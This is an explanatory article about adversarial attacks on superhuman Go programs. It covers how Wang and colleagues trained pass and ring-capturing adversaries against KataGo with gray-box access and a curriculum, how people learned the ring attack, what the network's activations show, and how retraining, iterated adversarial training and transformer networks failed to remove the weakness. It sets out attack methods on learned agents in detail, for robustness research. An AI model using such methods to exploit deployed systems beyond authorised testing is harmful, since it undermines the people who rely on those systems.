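In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries for contests between simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The original blocker, which had learned through self-play, won 47 per cent of its games. The adversary, which never stood up, won 86 per cent by contorting itself on the ground in ways that made the runner fall over.

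The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by feeding the runner a fixed, typical position for the blocker. This runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, because a blocker that did nothing won less than 1 per cent of its games.

The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many as their victims. They did less well at sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses at once. Against two of the three human-shaped wrestlers, they won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won. The victims were far less capable than people at the same sports, so the results did not show whether stronger programs had similar weaknesses.

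*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) describes a general way to train an approximate best response. The opponent searches ahead much as AlphaZero does, but takes the other side's moves from the program under test. The researchers first tried the method in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Against rough approximations of equilibrium play, it found between 95 and 99.9 per cent of the true exploitability.

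They then attacked two versions of AlphaZero at Go, which differed in how their value networks learned. Both used 800 visits a move. The trained opponents won roughly 20 per cent of games against one version and 40 per cent against the other. The less exploitable version was the weaker player, winning only 23 per cent of the games between the two. A developer who compared the versions only by playing them against each other would have chosen the more exploitable one.

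Timbers and colleagues got much better results by starting with an AlphaZero that used a single visit and raising the number in steps to 800. They put the adversary's win rate at around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues, who were working on their own attack at the same time, read the published chart as showing win rates of 90 per cent without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. They estimated that, at 800 visits, this AlphaZero's strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman.

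### How the adversary learns to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating in 2022. They trained two main adversaries with the same method. The pass adversary gets KataGo to end the game too early, and the later cyclic adversary captures a ring-shaped group that KataGo wrongly treats as safe.

The victim is frozen, meaning its network never changes during the attack, so only the adversary learns. A trick that works once is likely to keep working because the victim does not adapt to it.

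The adversary also has what the researchers call gray-box access. It can give KataGo's network any position and read the output, but it cannot see the network's weights, the numbers that determine the output. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary's network is small, needing about 1/48 as much computation per position as KataGo's, and it starts from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the access rule and might have produced a slightly better Go player instead of one that found KataGo's weaknesses.

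The main change is in the search, which picks the adversary's moves in the usual way but draws KataGo's replies at random from KataGo's own policy.

For example, suppose the adversary has a trap that wins unless KataGo finds one particular reply, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 5 per cent. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best move, so it eventually concentrates on the correct reply and values the trap at close to −1. The adversary's search meets the correct reply only one time in twenty, and values the trap at about

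0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

Joshi's search-contempt for chess also keeps the simulated opponent from improving, but it has to estimate that opponent's replies from the program's own search, whereas the method here gets them from the actual opponent.

The prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo searches, it will find some of the replies to which its policy gives too low a probability. Wang and colleagues also built a version of the adversary that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. This predicts the replies much better, but if the adversary uses 600 visits and KataGo 4,096, each of the adversary's moves could take nearly 2.5 million visits. They therefore trained with the version that uses only the policy to predict replies, and used the full-search version only in a few tests.

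After each game, the adversary's network learns only from the positions where it was the adversary's turn. If it learned from both sides' moves, as in self-play, it would start to imitate KataGo. Like KataGo, the network also learns from the final score and the ownership of each point, so it learns something even from a lost game.

An untrained network loses every game to a strong program, so it has no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the cyclic adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, and the adversary began against a very early one. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network, and it reached the strongest after ten steps. The researchers then let KataGo search, with 2 visits a move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. In this phase the adversary had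 to win 75 per cent of its games before each increase.

Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 days by the same measure, so the attack needed at most about 14 per cent as much computation. The adversary trained on around a million games, less than 2 per cent as many as KataGo's 57 million. Each of its games took more computation because KataGo searched so deeply in the later stages.

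Wang and colleagues closely tracked the compute used to train the adversary because high exploitability is not surprising in itself. A perfect player, or a version of KataGo trained for many more years, might also beat KataGo nearly every time simply by playing better. To show that an adversary was exploiting a specific weakness, they looked for one that took little compute to train and that lost to players KataGo beats.

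Timbers and colleagues give another reason to consider how much effort an attack takes. Two of their poker strategies had nearly the same exploitability, 1.01 and 1. One roughly approximated equilibrium play and the other folded every hand. The trained opponent learned to beat the folding strategy much more easily.

### The pass attack

The pass adversary came first and took only about 20 GPU-days to train. With 600 visits a move, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search.

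FAR AI, a research organisation that took part in the work, explains how the adversary wins on its website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary secures a small territory in one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The scattered stones still count under the Tromp-Taylor rules, so KataGo gets no points for empty areas that border them. The adversary scores its whole corner because KataGo has no stones there.

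In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After its last move before passing, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it then passed and lost by 86.

Many Go players thought this was a technicality. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several people argued that KataGo had trained under rules closer to human ones and was playing correctly by those rules.

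One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo trains under many rule sets and that its network receives the current rules as an input. The experiment used slightly modified Tromp-Taylor rules, which were the most common set in training, though David Wu put their share at no more than 20 per cent. The modification removes dead stones only inside territory whose surrounding groups could survive even if their owner never moved again. KataGo's groups in the published games weren't that secure, so it would have lost under its training rules too. The researchers had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to people.

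One critic withdrew the objection after checking the definition. KataGo's behaviour is also evidence against the objection, because with the same rules and a little search, the program finds that passing loses and keeps playing. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent when KataGo used 8 visits a move. When the adversary used the computation-heavy search that predicts KataGo's replies properly, it won 88 per cent of games at 8 visits and 8 per cent at 16. At 32 visits, the attack no longer worked.

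The pass attack therefore exposed a real error in KataGo's policy, but the error has little effect in normal use. One participant in the discussion reported that Wu was untroubled because the positions are artificial and search fixes the problem.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version, but the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, known as seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so neither player should move there. The patched program sometimes had to because it couldn't pass. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network's weights, learned to set up such positions, although it lost to the unpatched program.

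### Win rates as KataGo searches more

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary against the patched program. They also tested it on the original KataGo to make sure its success didn't depend on the patch. The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
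| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting. If it played each colour equally often, its average result was 0.973 − 0.027, or 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1.

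After 750 GPU-days of training, or 4.7 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, the adversary was winning 65 per cent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6 per cent, it was winning 94 per cent.

In the sample games on the cyclic-attack page of FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary wins or loses by large margins because it either captures a very large group or gains almost nothing. At 4,096 visits, its wins range from 47.5 to 133.5 points, and it lost two games by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

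More search helps KataGo, but slowly. The last two rows of the table are based on 50 games each, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 72 per cent result runs from about 58 to 84 per cent. The fall from 97.3 per cent is still too large to be luck. The adversary's lead shrinks from about 620 Elo points to 160 while KataGo's visits double about 11 times. KataGo therefore gains roughly 40 points per doubling, compared with the 150 to 250 that the KataGo site gives for ordinary games. The comparison is rough because the searches here are already very deep. The researchers also ran the largest searches on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, which makes each visit less useful.

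A Go expert on the team looked at why more search helped only partly. The expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an older version of the adversary at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

The finished adversary, which had trained against much deeper search, set traps that were harder to detect. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo made the decisive mistake about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the older version's games against a shallower search. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

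Making the original KataGo search more makes the attack less reliable, and training the attack then takes more compute. But more search isn't a realistic defense, because ten million visits already take over an hour a move on a good home computer.

The adversary, by contrast, did best with 128 to 600 visits of search and gained nothing from more, which suggests that its strategy doesn't depend on reading further ahead than KataGo.

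### A novice beats the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's joint first author and a novice at Go, played two games against each adversary. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against members of the public during a month on the KGS Go server, where it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

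These games were somewhat unfair to the adversary, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's. The researchers doubt that a better model of the opponent would have changed the outcome. The adversary's tricks don't carry over well even between KataGo networks. The finished cyclic adversary does well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a very early one.

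The novice's wins show that the training did not produce a stronger Go player. Like the opponent that always plays paper, the adversary does very well against one opponent and poorly against most others.

The wins don't show that a novice is harder to exploit than KataGo, although Wang and colleagues wrote in an early version of their paper that KataGo was, in this instance, less robust than human amateurs. The adversary had trained on about a million games against KataGo and none against Tony Wang. An adversary that could practise against a frozen copy of a novice would surely beat it, if only by playing better Go. KataGo is unusual because a player of beginner's strength can beat it almost every time.

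Some specialists in games with several players were not surprised that the attack worked, because textbooks explain that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The researchers who developed the attack replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected it to fail.

### What a failed search would mean

If a trained adversary never wins, the program may be hard to exploit, or the training may have been too short or badly designed. The adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on how often the best possible adversary would win, so a rate of zero is compatible with any level of exploitability.

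Several attempts to find errors in Go programs could have misled a tester. Without a curriculum, Timbers and colleagues' method won 20 to 40 per cent of its games, and someone who stopped there would have greatly underestimated AlphaZero's weakness. The pass adversary failed once KataGo used 32 visits, so search looked like a complete defence until a second adversary beat KataGo at 10 million visits. People had also been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either error.

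A failure to find errors is more informative if testers have tried several methods. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on games with very many players, describes training three opponents separately, each by a different method, and keeping the best result. Testers can also search for bad positions without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which takes less computation and works with any type of program. Testers can also run the same attack on a program with a known weakness. If the attack misses that weakness, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

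A failed search for a program's errors is most useful as evidence of how much computation an attack would need. At 4,096 visits, the patched KataGo lost about 65 per cent of its games to an adversary trained for 750 GPU-days. If the same method, with the same access to a newer program, found nothing after several thousand GPU-days, the newer program would be harder to exploit in this way, though a different attack might still succeed.

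## The encircled-group error in Go programs

The cyclic adversary captures a very large group of stones that forms a closed loop. KataGo and other strong Go programs misjudge such groups, and people have learned to exploit the mistake without a computer's help.

### How the attack works on the board

Kellin Pelrine, a 6 dan amateur who co-wrote Wang and colleagues' paper on the adversary, analysed a typical game. An early version of the adversary played White against KataGo, which used 1,600 visits per move.

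The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent. At move 20, the adversary started building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group had no room for two eyes, so by normal standards it was dead, and KataGo surrounded it. Elsewhere the adversary stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is more likely to ignore moves in an area where it is already strong.

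The black stones around the small white group eventually formed a ring. From move 74, the adversary built a second wall around the outside over more than 100 moves, leaving the ring with white stones on both sides. To survive, the ring had to make two eyes, connect to another black group or capture some of the stones enclosing it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that Pelrine thinks even someone a few months into the game might find. KataGo played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

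A ring needs space, and the adversary wins this way only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

### Counting liberties in a small example

The diagram shows part of a board, with B for a black stone, W for a white stone and a dot for an empty point. We assume that the outer white stones are alive and continue beyond the diagram, so the gaps in the wall are not escape routes.

```
W W W W W . W W
W B B B B B B W
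W B W W W W B W
. B W . . W B W
W B W W W W B W
W B B B B B B W
W W . W W W W W
```

The black ring has 18 stones and three liberties, at the gaps on the top, left and bottom. The white group inside has two liberties, the empty points in its centre.

White moves first and fills one gap, which leaves the ring with two liberties. Black has to attack the inner group immediately and plays on one of the centre points. White fills a second gap, and Black captures the inner group by taking the other centre point. The ring now has plenty of room for two eyes.

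If Black plays elsewhere after White's first move, White fills the second gap, and Black's attack is one move too slow. When Black plays in the centre, White fills the last gap and captures all 18 stones.

A player who went round the ring three times, counting every gap each time, would count nine liberties. With nine, Black could safely ignore White's first six moves, but the group really has only three, so Black can't ignore any.

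### KataGo's winning chance before the capture

KataGo usually puts its winning chance above 99 per cent for most of the game, then drops it suddenly, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. FAR AI gives the figures for a game in which KataGo used 4,096 visits a move:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
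| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring on move 273 and won by 140.5 points.

The estimate swung back and forth during a ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone and have to play elsewhere before recapturing. Moves elsewhere delay the capture of the ring and may have put it too many moves ahead for KataGo's search to find, so that the estimate again reflected the network's wrong value. Some of the swings may also have been justified, because the adversary often gives its opponent another chance after reaching a winning position.

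KataGo may escape without detecting the danger. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, had formed. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but played the wrong move. In the other six, KataGo broke through the outer wall, usually with moves that also made sense as ordinary ways to finish a won game.

### Other programs with the same error

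Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, which searched up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. In these games the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent.

These win rates of 6.1 and 3.5 per cent are low, but the adversary has a beginner's rank, and a player of that rank would normally have no chance. One of the researchers calculated that someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the top-ranked human would be among the world's best 250 players.

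An experienced Go player in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* explains that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudge the same final positions as KataGo but choose differently among moves that look about equally good. The low rates therefore don't mean that they judge rings better. The adversary has learned KataGo's habits, so another program can upset the adversary's plan without detecting the threat. If the plan needs ten replies that match KataGo's, and another program makes each one 75 per cent of the time, the plan works in only 0.75^10, or about 6 per cent, of games.

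David Wu entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method. All three badly misjudged them. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he recalls finding the problem in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo a couple of years before the attack. Wang and colleagues didn't know about it until their adversary learned to exploit it.

The evidence for other programs varies:

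| Program | Wins by the trained adversary | Wins by people using the attack | Misjudged test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 973 of 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | Yes | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | Yes | Yes |
| FineArt | – | Yes | Yes |
| SAI | – | Yes | – |
| Golaxy | – | – | Yes |
| MiniGo | – | – | Yes |

The test positions for FineArt and Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, come from a Bilibili video. They are weaker evidence than a lost game, because to win a game an opponent also has to get the program into such a position. People have done this against FineArt, but for Golaxy the video shows only that it misjudges rings once they are on the board.

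### Human wins without computer help

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then played several programs with no computer assistance. FAR AI lists the results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | No handicap | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Program received 3, 5 or 9 stones | Won at each handicap |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits a move | Won 6 of 9 |
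| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits a move | Won a published game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits a move | Won a published game |

JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, was the strongest program then available on the KGS server. Pelrine lost only one game to it without a handicap. He still captured the ring in that game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

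A nine-stone handicap is worth well over 100 points, and a professional who received it would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine, an amateur, gave nine stones to a Go program and won. That program was an older one from the same family as the program that gave Shin Jin-seo two stones.

In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He finished surrounding the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. The program can therefore form a ring without playing badly, and its mistake is failing to defend the ring later.

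*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* tells human players to start a group inside the program's area without worrying about making it live, and to stop the program's surrounding stones from breaking out. They should then fill those stones' liberties, even if the race looks hopeless. The program will often reply with slow moves elsewhere, as if it were far ahead.

People set up the ring against KataGo less reliably than the adversary does. But according to the same player in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, people usually close off every escape once they reach a winning position. The adversary often leaves escapes open because KataGo rarely uses them. The human version of the attack therefore works better against other programs.

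Some commentators objected that the credit belongs to the algorithm that discovered the attack, which needed a lot of computing power. Others compared Pelrine's study to a chess player using a computer to prepare for an opponent. Either way, the attack has to be simple enough for a person to remember and adapt, so it can't depend on an exact sequence of moves or pattern of stones.

### Why the network misjudges rings

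The loop itself appears to trigger the error. Wang and colleagues took positions containing a loop and broke it by changing one or two stones, while keeping the liberties, the safety of each group and the best next move the same. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

Another possible cause was the enemy group inside the ring. Wu tested this by editing positions so that the inner group was still surrounded but the stones around it no longer formed a loop, and the error disappeared. Whether the ring's liberties were mostly inside or outside it made no difference.

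Wu thinks the network has learned a counting method that works only on groups with ends. In effect, it starts somewhere on a group and follows the stones in every direction, adding up liberties or eyes until it runs out of stones. A ring has no end, so the network counts the same liberties or eyes again and again. It can handle small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are common in training and fit inside the area that a few layers can cover.

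This explanation fits convolutional networks, the type KataGo used at the time. Each layer updates every point of the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant liberty moves one step per layer. A full trip around the ring in the diagram takes 14 to 18 steps, and KataGo's network had more than 40 layers. A liberty count could therefore go round more than once unless the network also tracked where each liberty came from, which would be harder to learn.

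The edited positions show that the loop matters, but not what the network is counting. Liberties alone probably don't explain the error, because KataGo's network already receives liberty counts as an input. Wu suspects that eyes are a more likely explanation. Two eyes always keep a group alive, so a network that counts one eye twice will rate the group as almost certainly safe. A high liberty count is less decisive because it matters only relative to the opponent's.

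The convolutional design may make the error easier to learn, but the error doesn't seem to depend on it. The researchers tried convolutional networks whose layers cover a wider area, and the error remained. They caution that these networks learned from old KataGo games, so they may have copied KataGo's misjudgements. FAR AI later found the same weakness in a transformer, which can also pass information directly between distant points, and concluded that convolutions aren't the root cause.

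All these programs also had few chances to learn about rings. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1 per cent of natural games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. That would be fewer than 57,000 of the 57 million games KataGo had trained on before the attack, and those games would vary in the ring's size, eyes and liberties, and in the state of the group inside.

Even in these games, the wrong method often gives the right answer. An eye is normally false if the opponent can destroy it by capturing part of the surrounding chain. In a ring, those stones may stay connected around the other side, so two false eyes can keep the whole group alive.

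Self-play may also reinforce the error, because a ring that neither copy attacks survives and so appears to have been safe. This is plausible, but the experiments with edited positions don't test it. Wu's general claim that rings were too rare has more support, since KataGo's evaluations of them began to change after he added a small number of ring positions to its training.

Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that the main cause is a combination of scarce data and the way convolutional networks pass information. He wrote this before the transformer result, which shifts the evidence away from convolutions and towards scarce data.

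### What researchers found inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues also looked at KataGo's activations, the numbers each layer calculates before the network produces a policy and value. They compared positions with a complete ring and almost identical positions where the ring was broken. They also compared the attacked network with later versions trained on ring positions.

The layer the researchers numbered 26 has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. Two or three of these channels stood out. Breaking the ring changed them across the entire board, and so did training on ring positions. The change was weaker when the ring was safe. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed no unusual change.

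These channels are therefore closely linked to the error, but they may not cause it. The differences between the older network and those trained on rings were already noticeable in earlier layers, especially around layer 21. A change across the whole board could also reflect a changed estimate of who is winning. Altering the channels directly and checking whether KataGo then evaluates rings correctly would be a stronger test, and Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of intervention as a next step.

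Other researchers have studied how Leela Zero reads ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* argues that a Go network ought to have a concept of liberties that works for groups of any size and shape. The failure on rings suggests the network has only an approximation of this concept. Wu has recommended looking for eye counting first, because a network needs to count only to two, so mistakes should be easier to detect.

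### Why more search helps only in part

Search can correct the network's evaluation if it reaches a position where the ring has been captured. Until then, almost every position it examines contains the same ring, and the network puts KataGo's chance of winning near 99 per cent in each, so averaging the values doesn't correct the error.

The search is also unlikely to follow the moves that lead to the capture. Suppose White needs four more moves, and KataGo's policy gives each a 5 per cent probability when its turn comes. If the search followed the policy exactly, only one line in 160,000 would contain all four, compared with one in 400 if White needed just two. A real search shifts towards moves that turn out well, but White's moves don't look good until a line gets close to the capture.

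Earlier in its training, the adversary could beat low-search versions of KataGo by attacking large groups that had few liberties and often weren't rings. KataGo could usually save such a group until the move before the capture, and a moderate search was enough to defeat this method. The adversary began to beat versions with more search only when it learned to build rings that were doomed several moves before they were captured.

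KataGo can need a lot of search to avoid even a short trap. Wang and colleagues tested it on six positions where the capture came three moves after its last chance to save the ring. With 5,000 visits, it chose a wrong move in all six. With 500,000, it found the right move in five. In the sixth, it was still wrong at one million visits but right at 2.5 million.

These tests also help explain why KataGo loses less often when it searches more. In full games, deeper search might help only because the adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately, or because KataGo builds fewer rings. The six test positions already contained a ring, and the adversary was not involved, so the improvement came from KataGo choosing better moves.

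A deeper search helps only if it finds the capture while the ring can still escape, and the adversary can learn to cut off that escape earlier. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newer adversary won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits a move, even though that version had already trained on ring positions.

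## Attempts to repair the error by more training or a new network

Adding rings to the training games should fix the ring error if it comes from scarce data, and a different kind of network should fix it if it comes from convolutional layers. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues at FAR AI tested both ideas and a third defence, in which a program and an adversary take turns training against each other. Every repair stopped the old attack most of the time, but when the researchers attacked the repaired programs with the method that had produced the original adversary, every program lost to a new attack.

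The researchers wanted a program that doesn't lose through mistakes an ordinary player would easily avoid, and that nobody can beat reliably after a small amount of training. None of the repaired programs met either standard. They still lost to the rings, which an amateur can defend against almost every time.

### Training on ring positions

David Wu began the first repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Online players then found other kinds of ring, and as Wu added positions with these, the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

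This worked well against the original adversary. FAR AI reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it (94.1 per cent). The 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions.

But Wang and colleagues also trained the adversary further, against the May 2023 network, until it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained it against the December 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions for a full year. The resulting adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. The researchers estimate that 64 visits are enough to make that network superhuman.

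This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. The researchers suspect that Wu's training had removed many of the easier variants, so the adversary had to specialise in one that still worked.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attack to KataGo's training. By May, the same adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 per cent to 3 per cent. The researchers trained another adversary, which builds a larger, more elongated ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

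People could learn these attacks too, though with more difficulty than before. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website, Kellin Pelrine failed more than 20 times with the first of the two newer rings before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits, because KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. Pelrine finally won with a move that filled one of the ring's liberties and also threatened to capture a string of stones attached to the ring. The threat was valuable by itself, and KataGo missed its last chance to save the ring. The larger ring was easier for a person to use, and Pelrine won with it against the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

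### The gift attack

The researchers also tried to find an attack that doesn't use rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

The trick depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. In the simplest case, three points A, B and C lie in a row, with a KataGo stone (K) on B. The adversary's stones (X) occupy the other points next to A and B, and KataGo's stones occupy the other points next to C.

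```
                                   A B C
Starting position                  . K .
KataGo plays A                     K K .
Adversary plays C, captures two    . . X
KataGo recaptures at B: illegal    . K .
```

The recapture would restore the starting position exactly, which superko forbids, so KataGo has to play somewhere else first. The adversary then plays B, which turns A into an eye. If the adversary's group already had one eye, the second brings it back to life. KataGo could have prevented this by playing C or by not playing A. Even without superko, KataGo would have lost two stones and won back one.

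In a game on the FAR AI page, KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98 per cent by move 24. From move 206, it offered several gifts that did no harm, because the adversary's group had no other eye. The adversary made an eye after move 263. KataGo offered another gift on move 344, and the group was alive three moves later. The same thing happened on the other side of the board from move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

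KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. But Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. He suspects that the network overgeneralises from the many positions where the rule makes no difference. Older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, although this adversary rarely sets them up in games against those networks.

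The ring attack still works against deep searches, but the gift attack soon fails as KataGo's visits increase. This is probably because the damage follows within a few moves of the gift, so a moderate search can find it. Pelrine made the gift attack work only when KataGo had one visit per move, and failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

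The gift attack therefore matters more as evidence that KataGo had another serious blind spot besides rings than as a practical threat. A year of training on rings could not have helped with the second blind spot.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method requires someone to find a bad position and add it to the training data. The second defence automates this. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, the network played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. When its win rate stopped improving, the researchers froze the network and trained the adversary against it.

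The network quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on, though it rarely reached 100 per cent. Its final version also beat all the earlier adversaries. The ninth adversary, which the network had not trained against, won 59 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

All nine adversaries captured rings and differed mainly in the group they built inside the ring. In one round this group was alive, in the next it was very large, and later versions included a ko or formed a small diamond. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the network seems to have learned to handle the variants it had seen without learning the general rule.

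To imitate an outsider, the researchers also trained two adversaries that had no access to the networks from the earlier rounds. Both learned distinct ring attacks that worked only against shallow searches:

- **Splitting a joint:** The adversary leaves many of its own stones open to capture and lets KataGo form a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them, which normally can't be separated because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the player fills the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects, which fills its own last liberty, and loses the whole ring. This attack won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits and 4 per cent at 4,096.
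- **Passing first:** The adversary passes for its first few moves and then builds a ring. It won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. When it had Black, KataGo could have won at once by passing too, because of komi, but a setting in the tests prevented this.

The nine rounds therefore made the program harder to attack from scratch when it searches deeply. How much harder is uncertain, because an adversary can improve suddenly. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that beat deep searches. The ninth adversary also showed that the repaired network still could not handle some rings at 65,536 visits.

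The repair somewhat weakened the network's general play. When both used 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the repaired version, a lead of about 115 Elo points. The researchers had expected some loss because they used a much larger share of adversarial games than Wu did.

### A transformer instead of convolutions

For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer. This kind of network divides the board into patches, here two points by two, and can link distant patches directly instead of passing information step by step. They trained the network entirely on its own games, so it couldn't have copied the error from KataGo.

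They estimated that with 32,768 visits it played at the level of the strongest professionals. With 65,536, it won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, FAR AI's page on the experiment, it lost the other game to Ryan Li after going wrong in the flying knife, the long corner sequence that Shin later used against KataGo. KataGo had also once had trouble with this sequence, and Wu had corrected the problem with hand-made positions, as he later did for rings.

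The original adversary had never played a transformer before, but it won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits.

These results make it very unlikely that convolutions are necessary for the error. They are weaker evidence about how a much stronger transformer would do, since this one was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for the 2022 KataGo network. The researchers accept that a deeper transformer might avoid the error, but they now think self-play is a more likely cause than convolutions.

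### Networks that mix both kinds of layer

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks may do better than one that uses only one kind. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes ResTNet, which alternates the two. The researchers compared a version with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network with ten convolutional blocks, both trained on the same million games between strong human players.

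They tested the networks on 24 positions from FAR AI's published games, each of which already contained a ring. The original adversary played each position 30 times against both networks:

| Measure | Convolutions only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Error in predicting who will own the stones | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |
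| Win rate against four early KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

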